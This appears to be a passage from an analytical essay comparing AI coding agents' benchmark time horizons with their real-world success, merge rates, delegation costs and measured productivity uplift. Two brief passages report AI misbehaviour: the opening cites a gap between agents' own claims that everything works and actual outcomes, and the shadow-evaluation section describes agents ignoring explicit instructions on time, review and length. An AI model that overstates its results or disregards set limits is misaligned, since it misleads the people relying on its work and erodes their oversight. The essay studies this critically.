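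The 18-point gap applies to the agent's own report that everything works, which is often what a person sees first after delegating a task. It should not be subtracted from a benchmark score, since tests like SWE-bench's are already hidden from the agent. The gap may be smaller for ordinary work, since Cole and colleagues kept tasks partly because agents struggled with them, and in two cases the hidden data come from different machines or regions by design. Without those two cases, the gap is 12 points.

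### Why merge rates on GitHub look better

GitHub projects merge agents' pull requests more often than METR's results would suggest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests it studied, ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. But a merge on GitHub often involves no independent reviewer.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Hua estimated that access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so there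 may have been no effect.

This is only weak evidence that better models don't produce more acceptable work. In a sample of 2,019 of the pull requests, Hua found that 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from any other account, so the merge rate mainly reflects people accepting their own agents' work. The developers were also already merging over 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for the rate to rise with a better model.

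A merge doesn't prove that the code is right, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes that agents made to speed up software, only 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered the improvement. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the unfixed code, a fault that FrontierCode's check on new tests would catch. A maintainer's decision covers more than a test does, but a hurried maintainer can miss problems that a good test would find.

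### Whether better models close the gap

METR's March data are weak evidence that the gap was growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap widened on Sphinx and pytest but not on scikit-learn. METR considers the size of the gap well established and its trend unknown, which seems right.

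With the same five models and the same method, the gap between passing tests and being accepted by a reviewer was 18 points on scikit-learn and 43 on pytest. A company that wants to discount benchmark scores for this gap would have to measure it on its own code.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the problems and grading rules, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some rules are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging a patch. A patch that breaks any blocker scores zero, and other patches get partial or full credit for quality. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers than version 1.0, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

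| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

The two strongest models kept about 80% of their scores under the tougher review, while Kimi K3 kept 40% (last column). This suggests that better models lose a smaller share of their scores to demanding reviewers, but the tasks in version 2.0 are also larger, and weaker models may have failed to solve more of them.

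These scores are lower bounds on mergeability as Cognition defines it. Since no patch can earn more than full marks, Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its patches cleared every blocker. Cognition also sets a high bar. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged change. Unlike METR, Cognition doesn't divide the scores by a pass rate for human work.

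However, maintainers only write the rules, and tests and language models apply them to the patches, so an agent could satisfy the rules and still produce a patch that the rules' author dislikes. A FrontierCode score also combines failures from wrong code with failures from code that works but isn't fit to merge, so it can't be subtracted from a SWE-bench score to update METR's 24-point difference. Updating that figure would require maintainers' decisions on late-2026 patches that have already passed their tests, ideally with a chance for the agents to reply.

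## Success on the work people actually delegate

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench and FrontierCode take their tasks from real projects, but their builders choose tasks with known solutions and specify what counts as success. Everyday requests come without a known solution or a definition of success. Someone might ask an agent to fix a bug that nobody can reproduce, or describe a job in one vague sentence and sort out the details later.

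OpenAI reviewed records of its own researchers' sessions with coding agents to find out how often agents succeed at this kind of work. The agents succeeded far less often than METR's formula predicts for the best current models. Naam has used the figures to argue that METR's graph misleads people about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

### From session records to success rates

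Session records include the user's request and what the agent did, but not how long the task would take a person, and often not whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI fills in both with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the sessions. The classifier estimates how long each task would take a human, which places it in a band such as two to four hours, and looks for evidence of the outcome. The success rate for each band is the number of successes divided by the total of successes and failures. OpenAI also counts human interventions to calculate how often agents succeed without help.

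Suppose a developer asks an agent to build an invoice feature, and the classifier estimates the job at 16 hours. If the feature goes live, the request is a success. If it goes live but the developer had to step in halfway to point out an existing date function, the request is a success with an intervention. If the developer closes the window and never mentions the feature again, the outcome is uncertain.

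OpenAI's September figures exclude requests with uncertain outcomes. This doesn't bias the success rate if those requests succeeded as often as the rest, but we can't tell from the records whether they did. If 30 of every 100 requests are uncertain and 46% of the other 70 succeed, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. People tend to use work that succeeds, and that use leaves traces in the records, so a rate in the lower half of that range seems more likely.

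The estimated hours are also uncertain. When METR's researchers estimated task lengths, 80% of their estimates fell within a factor of four of the true value. OpenAI's bands are only a factor of two wide, so a classifier of similar accuracy would put many requests in the wrong band. Such errors make neighbouring bands look more alike than they are and flatten the curve.

The classifier's estimate also depends on whose hours it is meant to count. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues ran a similar pipeline on requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated the hours "an experienced human" would need. If "experienced" means familiar with the project, the estimate for the same job is much lower.

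### OpenAI's success rates in 2026

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) on 6 September, covering January to July. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for requests that agents completed without human intervention. The last column of the table shows the results of METR's formula for the middle of each band, using a 27-hour horizon and the two slopes from the section on measurement.

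| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | METR's formula, 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 80% to 87% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 72% to 79% |

The unaided success rate doubled in the shorter band and nearly tripled in the longer one within seven months, but both rates are still about half of what the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because 27 hours is METR's figure for the best public models, and OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker or stronger ones.

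Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The remaining 75% includes work that succeeded after a person helped, so Udinmwen (2026) overstates the failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by saying that agents failed three quarters of such tasks.

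In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so agents succeeded more than twice as often with help available as they did alone. If that proportion still held in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean an overall rate above 70%. The proportion has probably fallen, because unaided success has risen so fast, but many of the requests that count against agents in the table probably succeeded with help.

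This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" whose work includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines an intern as doing well-defined tasks "under human direction", so an agent that fails most day-long tasks when left alone can still qualify if someone steers it.

### How choosing what to delegate changes the rate

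OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. The effect could be large. A team that delegated only monitoring, at 79% success, and inference code, at 25%, would have an overall success rate of 30% if one request in ten were for monitoring. With the same agent, the rate would be 47% if four in ten were.

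There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, which had the 79% success rate. Some of these jobs are probably too short for the two-to-four-hour band, so their growth might not explain much of the rise there.

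Users can also become more ambitious, which lowers the success rate. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping requests by length removes part of this effect, but a four-hour request in October may still be vaguer or harder than one in March.

The success rate excludes work that researchers keep for themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor,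 GPT-6.2 Astra. If researchers delegated more planning and research judgement, the success rate could fall even as agents did more valuable work.

So the doubling comes partly from more capable agents and partly from users getting better at choosing what to delegate. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to use agents, since the company benefits from both. Forecasters need to separate the two because learning which requests suit an agent can raise the success rate only up to a limit.

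### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not a threefold speed-up

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent run time each) for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans had worked.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, noted that this ratio measures how long agents run, not discoveries, successful experiments or researchers' productivity, though it sounds close to a threefold speed-up. The ratio also sounds less impressive in hours. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours, so one agent running day and night for each researcher would nearly reach it.

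Run time counts failed work in full. If a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and keeps one result, all four add to the total, as does an agent that repeats one mistake for hours. Run time can also understate what agents do, because they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent-workday could therefore represent several days of human work or none, so the number of agent-workdays gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gain.

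According to The Rundown AI, the November report put the figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, eleven times its earlier level. More than two in three researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more simultaneous agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's daily inference use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Some of this increase may come from more expensive models and changes to the software around them.

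The November report also asked 101 people a hypothetical question about keeping access to frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them, or 1.7 times as much per person. This is only an impression, but it comes from people who work with the agents all day, and it is well below 3.1 or 5.7.

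Other figures in the September report are closer to actual output, though OpenAI treated them with care. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers' computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours because fewer people came. This drop in requests for help is better evidence of useful work than run time, because researchers who used to need a colleague's help were apparently getting it from an agent.

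### Real work tested outside OpenAI

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be ranked against OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on the work people chose to delegate.

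Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoided the problem of users choosing what to delegate by testing models on its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which Epoch graded by the standards it expects of its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria may not be usable, so this isn't a 65% success rate. But the AI had failed every task in February, when one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his own job.

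*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations" by a team at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent works on the same research as an existing study. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how much time to spend exploring, how often to have their work reviewed by AI tools and how long the paper could be. A manager would notice these failures, which an automatic test of the final code would miss.

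### Naam's comparison

Naam compares internal horizons from OpenAI and Google with benchmark horizons extrapolated to the same models, all at 80% success. Google published the data on its own use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam also compared the two companies' internal horizons with that of the strongest model available from any company on 1 September, which has an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

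| Compared with the internal 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon, from Naam's ratios | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Extrapolated benchmark horizon, same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Extrapolated benchmark horizon, strongest model | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Naam attributes the gap mainly to the way benchmarks are built. Evaluators need tasks that a machine can score as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut work over messy real jobs. He credits METR with understanding this. The weaker results that Kinniment and colleagues found on tasks requiring judgement support his explanation, as does the agreement between two companies with different models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI has brought "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google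 and that humans remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

### Whether the benchmark horizon is too high

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam uses horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not horizons that METR measured. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. An error in the conversion would change every ratio that depends on it.

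Naam's extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success looks too high. METR's November update found horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. In METR's data, 80% horizons have been five to ten times shorter than 50% horizons, so 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 2.7 to 5.4 hours at 80%. That is 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. The strongest model in Naam's comparison may be one that METR didn't test, which would explain some of the difference. But the 33-fold ratio also looks too high, since it implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, more than METR's results suggest for the best public models.

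Comments on a blog post by Benjamin Todd show how much such conversions can matter. Anthropic's Claude Mythos seemed to be in line with the existing trend on ECI, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months. One commenter pointed out that both readings came from the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted into ECI values for an earlier chart.

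One objection Naam addresses is the choice of ECI. His ratios for the AI 2027 scenario don't depend on ECI, but because the scenario is a forecast, they show only that it was too high.

Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, the 133 and 177 would partly reflect the difference between companies, because they compare the best model from any company with the internal results of only two. The 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare each company's internal results with the benchmark horizons of its own models. Whether Anthropic's staff get longer horizons from their models is unknown, and he criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

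### Whether the internal horizon is too low

The internal horizons are also inferred, because companies record success rates for groups of tasks, not horizons. As a rough check, I fitted METR's formula to OpenAI's two October rates, 46% and 35%. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, a slope of 0.66 and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes.

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is much less reliable than the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. Both bands cover tasks of two hours or more, so the formula has to extrapolate far below them to reach 80%. If rounding put OpenAI's percentages off by up to half a point, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the internal one, which is probably the most solid version of Naam's comparison.

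A 12-fold gap could come from a difference in whose hours are counted. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows the project, a newcomer might need 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, and the two horizons might agree. If it estimates a newcomer's time, the gap is real. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, which fits either reading. The errors that ErnestScribbler examined in METR's own human times change horizons by a factor of about 2.3, too little to explain the gap.

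Time horizons also differ this much between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A research organisation's requests include much that METR's tasks leave out, so METR would expect a shorter horizon on them.

### Requests that nobody could complete

Some requests are impossible because, for example, the bug is in another company's software or the experiment depends on a file that no longer exists. METR doesn't use tasks like these, but they lower the success rate in a company's records. Naam lists this among the objections to his own argument.

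Suppose a fixed share *q* of requests is impossible at every length and the model succeeds on the rest according to METR's formula. The horizon at success rate *p* is then:

horizon = h × ((1 − q)/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.86.

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 5.4 hours |
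| 10% | 21 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 15% | 18 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 18% | 16 hours | 22 minutes |
| 20% | 15 hours | None |

When 18% of requests are impossible, the same model's 80% horizon falls to about a fifteenth of its original length. Requests that the classifier wrongly marks as failures have the same effect. An 80% horizon from real use is therefore sensitive to both, and a ratio of 33 at this threshold reflects the requests as much as the model.

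But impossible requests can't account for the low rates in longer tasks. Between 42% and 56% of all requests would have to be impossible to bring the formula's predictions down to the 46% and 35% that OpenAI reported. Researchers would probably stop delegating such tasks if about half their requests were impossible. So the objection greatly weakens Naam's ratios at 80% but leaves most of the 12-fold gap at 50%.

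### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap would push back the dates in METR-based forecasts by a fixed number of months, but a widening gap would mean the forecasts use the wrong growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

OpenAI's rates for March and October partly support him. Fitting the formula to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

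| Fitted to OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon barely moved, and rounding alone could explain the change. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is still fast exponential growth but slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR found on benchmark tasks. At METR's rate, the horizon would have grown 3.8 times in seven months. Over that period, the gap between the benchmark horizon and the horizon on delegated work widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about three at 80%.

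The two horizons diverge because success rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. A growing share of impossible or poorly specified requests would produce this pattern by holding down the success rate on short tasks, where the model would otherwise almost always succeed. A constant share would not, because it would reduce each month's horizon by the same factor. Better models would not obviously produce the pattern either. As researchers come to trust their agents more, they may well delegate more doubtful requests, just as Codex users delegated longer ones. If so, the internal 80% horizon understates how much the models have improved.

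OpenAI could test this by giving its newest model a sample of the requests that researchers made in March, using the same files and classifier. Any rise in success would then come from the model rather than from different requests.

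## The human hours that delegation still needs

A success rate doesn't show how many hours delegation saves. Someone has to describe the task and read the result even when the agent succeeds, and when it fails, the work still has to be done.

### The arithmetic of handing over a task

Suppose a developer delegates a task, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't acceptable. The expected human time is:

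expected hours = S + R + (1 − p) × H

*S* is the time it takes to specify the task, *R* the time to review the result, *H* the time to do the job by hand, and *p* the chance that the agent's work is acceptable. The developer always spends *S* and *R*, but spends *H* only when the agent fails. The agent's run time is left out because the developer can do something else while the agent works.

For the invoice feature, *H* is 16 hours, and *S* and *R* together come to 3.

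| Chance of acceptable work | Expected human hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.4 | −1.4 |
| 19% (3/16) | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | 11 | 5 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 13 |

Delegating saves time on average once *p* exceeds (S + R)/H, which is 3/16 here. An agent that fails three times out of four would still save the developer an average of one hour. At the 35% unaided success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours, delegating a six-hour task saves time on average if specifying and reviewing together take less than 2.1 hours.

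However, *p* is the chance that the work is acceptable, not that it passes a test. A model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 61% chance of passing on a 16-hour task. If reviewers accept only half of what passes, as METR's maintainers roughly did, *p* is about 30%, and the developer spends 14.1 hours instead of 16.

### Missed errors and repairs

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of the faulty results, and each one that slips through costs *L* hours later, the formula becomes:

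expected hours = S + R + (1 − p) × (c × H + (1 − c) × L)

If the reviewer catches 80% of faulty invoice features, and each one missed leads to 40 hours of complaints, diagnosis and fixes, the expected time at *p* = 0.5 rises from 11 hours to 13.4. The break-even chance of success doubles from 19% to 37.5%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because it leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the work by hand.

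Most people would repair a nearly finished feature rather than throw it away, which has the opposite effect. In METR's study of 18 real issues, fixing an agent's pull request would have taken an estimated 54% of the time the original work took. At that ratio, repairing a failed invoice feature takes 8.6 hours, and the expected time at *p* = 0.5 falls to 7.3 hours. Delegation saves time even if the agent never delivers acceptable work, because 3 hours plus 8.6 is less than 16.

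That is probably too optimistic. METR's staff estimated the repair times by comparing each pull request with the human solution. A developer with a new task wouldn't have that solution, and finding out what is wrong can take longer than fixing it.

### OpenAI's model of trying, reviewing and redoing

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used a similar formula for office work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, and other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

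On the 220 tasks in the public set, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess it. Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated the time for someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

*M* is the model's run time, and *w* is how often graders preferred the model's work to the human's. Unlike the delegation formula, this one counts run time but leaves out specification time, because the prompts already existed. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered someone who keeps retrying until the result is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w.

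| Model | Win rate | Speed-up from run time alone | Try once, then redo | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as the experts, but the speed-up falls to 1.12 times once review time and failed attempts are included. Trying once and retrying break even at the same win rate, (M + R)/H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time and H is the expert's time. That rate is about 28%. Above it, each retry saves more time than it takes on average. Below it, as with GPT-4o, retrying loses more time.

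The retry column gives every attempt the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues consider this too harsh, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But METR's data suggest that plain retries do worse than the formula predicts, because a model that fails a task once usually fails it again. With GPT-5's figures, two attempts give a speed-up of 1.21 if the attempts are independent. If the second attempt fails whenever the first does, the speed-up is 0.94, which is slower than not using the model.

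The standard for "good enough" matters even more. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of those losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. If a company accepted all the work that wasn't bad or catastrophic, *p* would be about 82% instead of 39%, and trying once would give a speed-up of 2.2.

About 3% of the tasks GPT-5 lost were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer. These make up nearly 2% of all its work, and the model of time savings omits the harm they cause. Trying GPT-5 once saves 44 minutes per task, but if reviewers missed every catastrophe, harm equivalent to an average of 40 hours each would cancel that saving.

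Specification time is also left out. Experts rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, but a busy manager's request seldom is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Writing less therefore lowers *S* but also *p*. Experience may improve the trade-off. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject.

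GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would win more often. But even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the output.

### Review time that grows with the task

Reviewing a 16-hour feature takes longer than reviewing a one-hour fix. In GDPval, review took 27% of the time needed to do the work. The table assumes that this ratio holds for tasks of every length, that specifying a task takes one hour, and that every pass is acceptable. It uses METR's formula for a model with a 27-hour horizon and the steeper slope of 0.86.

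| Task length | Chance of success | Specifying and reviewing | Expected human hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 1.3 hours | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 5.4 hours | 80% | 2.5 hours | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 hours | 61% | 5.3 hours | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| 27 hours | 50% | 8.3 hours | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| 54 hours | 36% | 15.6 hours | 50.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 hours | 24% | 28 hours | 103.5 | −3.5 |

A 27-hour task at the model's 50% horizon still takes a person about 22 hours when delegated. Very short tasks aren't worth describing to the model, and very long ones fail too often to justify the review. For tasks in between, delegation saves at most a third of the time. Repairing failed output would increase these savings, and stricter review would reduce them.

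If the horizon grew tenfold to 270 hours, the chance of success on the 16-hour task would rise to 92%, but the expected human time would fall only from 11.5 hours to 6.6. Most of the remaining time goes to specification and review, which a longer horizon doesn't reduce. To save much more, people would have to spend less time on each review, for example by relying on better tests, and accept whatever errors get through.

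### METR's randomised trial and why the second one failed

Formulas like these need values for *S*, *R* and *p* that few people know for their own work. Trials avoid this problem by measuring total time. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

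*The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems interview with one of the researchers, reports forecasts of a speed-up ranging from 24% to 40%. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval +2% to +39%). At those rates, a task that takes 16 hours without AI would take 19 hours with it, while the developer would believe it had taken about 13.

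The 18 issues in METR's repair study came from this trial and help explain the slowdown. On the average issue, repairing the agent's attempt would have taken only 36 minutes less than doing the work by hand, so delegation would have saved time only if prompting and reading the result took less than that.

These results are now out of date. One participant noted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become much more capable within months of the study.

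METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

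Many developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

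Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer holds those two tasks back from the trial, it measures 5%.

The time records were also unreliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. Others didn't finish tasks they had submitted when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially.

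*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether AI sped up some tasks much more than others. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So the developers had some idea which tasks would benefit, which makes it more worrying that they withheld some from the experiment.

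### Time savings in session transcripts

METR (2026) tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated from a summary of each session how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent, and the ratios ranged from 1.5 to 13.

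METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. It had only 34 human estimates to check the model's against. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, but mostly higher. The model also tended to count a task as successful when the user simply closed the session.

METR's measure of human time probably also omits some review time, which matters in the delegation formula. METR counted each ten-minute window in which the person typed a message, so a developer who spent half an hour reading the agent's code without typing would have added nothing to the total.

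The person with the highest factor ran an average of more than 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents lets one person oversee more work, though the extra work may not all have been worth doing. METR's trials couldn't capture this effect because they covered one task at a time.

Anthropic used a similar method on 100,000 conversations with Claude and estimated that AI cuts the time for a task by 80%. The average task would take a person 1.4 hours without AI, so it would take about 17 minutes with it. But Anthropic couldn't count the time people spend checking the work after they leave the conversation. If checking took 27% as long as doing the task without AI, as in GDPval, the total would be about 40 minutes and the saving 53%.

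### Time saved on work nobody would have done

METR's staff also did work with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. For one person whose pull requests METR checked, 3.5 out of 8 wouldn't have existed without AI, and those made up about 47% of the time that all 8 were estimated to take without it. Counting those hours as saved overstates the gain, because nobody would have spent them.

Suppose an invoice feature would take a developer 16 hours to build by hand but is worth only 5 hours of the developer's time, so the company would never have built it that way. With an agent, the feature needs 3 hours of a developer's attention, so the company builds it. The company appears to save 13 hours but gains only 2. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks".

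METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a person's uplift:

- **Uplift on old tasks** compares the time with and without AI for the tasks the person did before AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** makes the same comparison for the tasks the person chooses now that AI is available.
- **Uplift in value** compares how much the person's work is worth, allowing for the change in tasks.

Uplift on old tasks is usually the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI makes quick to do. Uplift on new tasks is usually the highest because it counts all the new work as if people would have done it by hand. Uplift in value lies between them.

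In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old tasks would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%.

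The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some of the work a lot. In a similar example from METR, where pull requests became five times as fast, the gains were 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Transcript studies measure something like uplift on new tasks, so they give the highest figure of the three.

The same ambiguity affects an example in METR's transcript study. A researcher spends four hours coding with AI at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. METR gives the uplift as 2.5, because the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI. But if coding took up half of an eight-hour day before AI, then AI would shorten that day to 5 hours, an uplift of 1.6. If coding and meetings are valued as in the document example, the uplift in value is 2.

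The ranking depends on people choosing their tasks well. METR notes that people act on their own estimates of how much AI helps, and these may be wrong, as they were in the first trial. Someone who delegates jobs that are quicker to do by hand could end up with less valuable output than before.

### What people report about their own work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. METR also asked one of these three questions about other years. The median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 for March 2027.

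You would expect this gap between speed and value if people use AI for a lot of work that is quick to do but not very important. In METR's fivefold example, the uplift is 3 on new tasks and about 2.2 in value.

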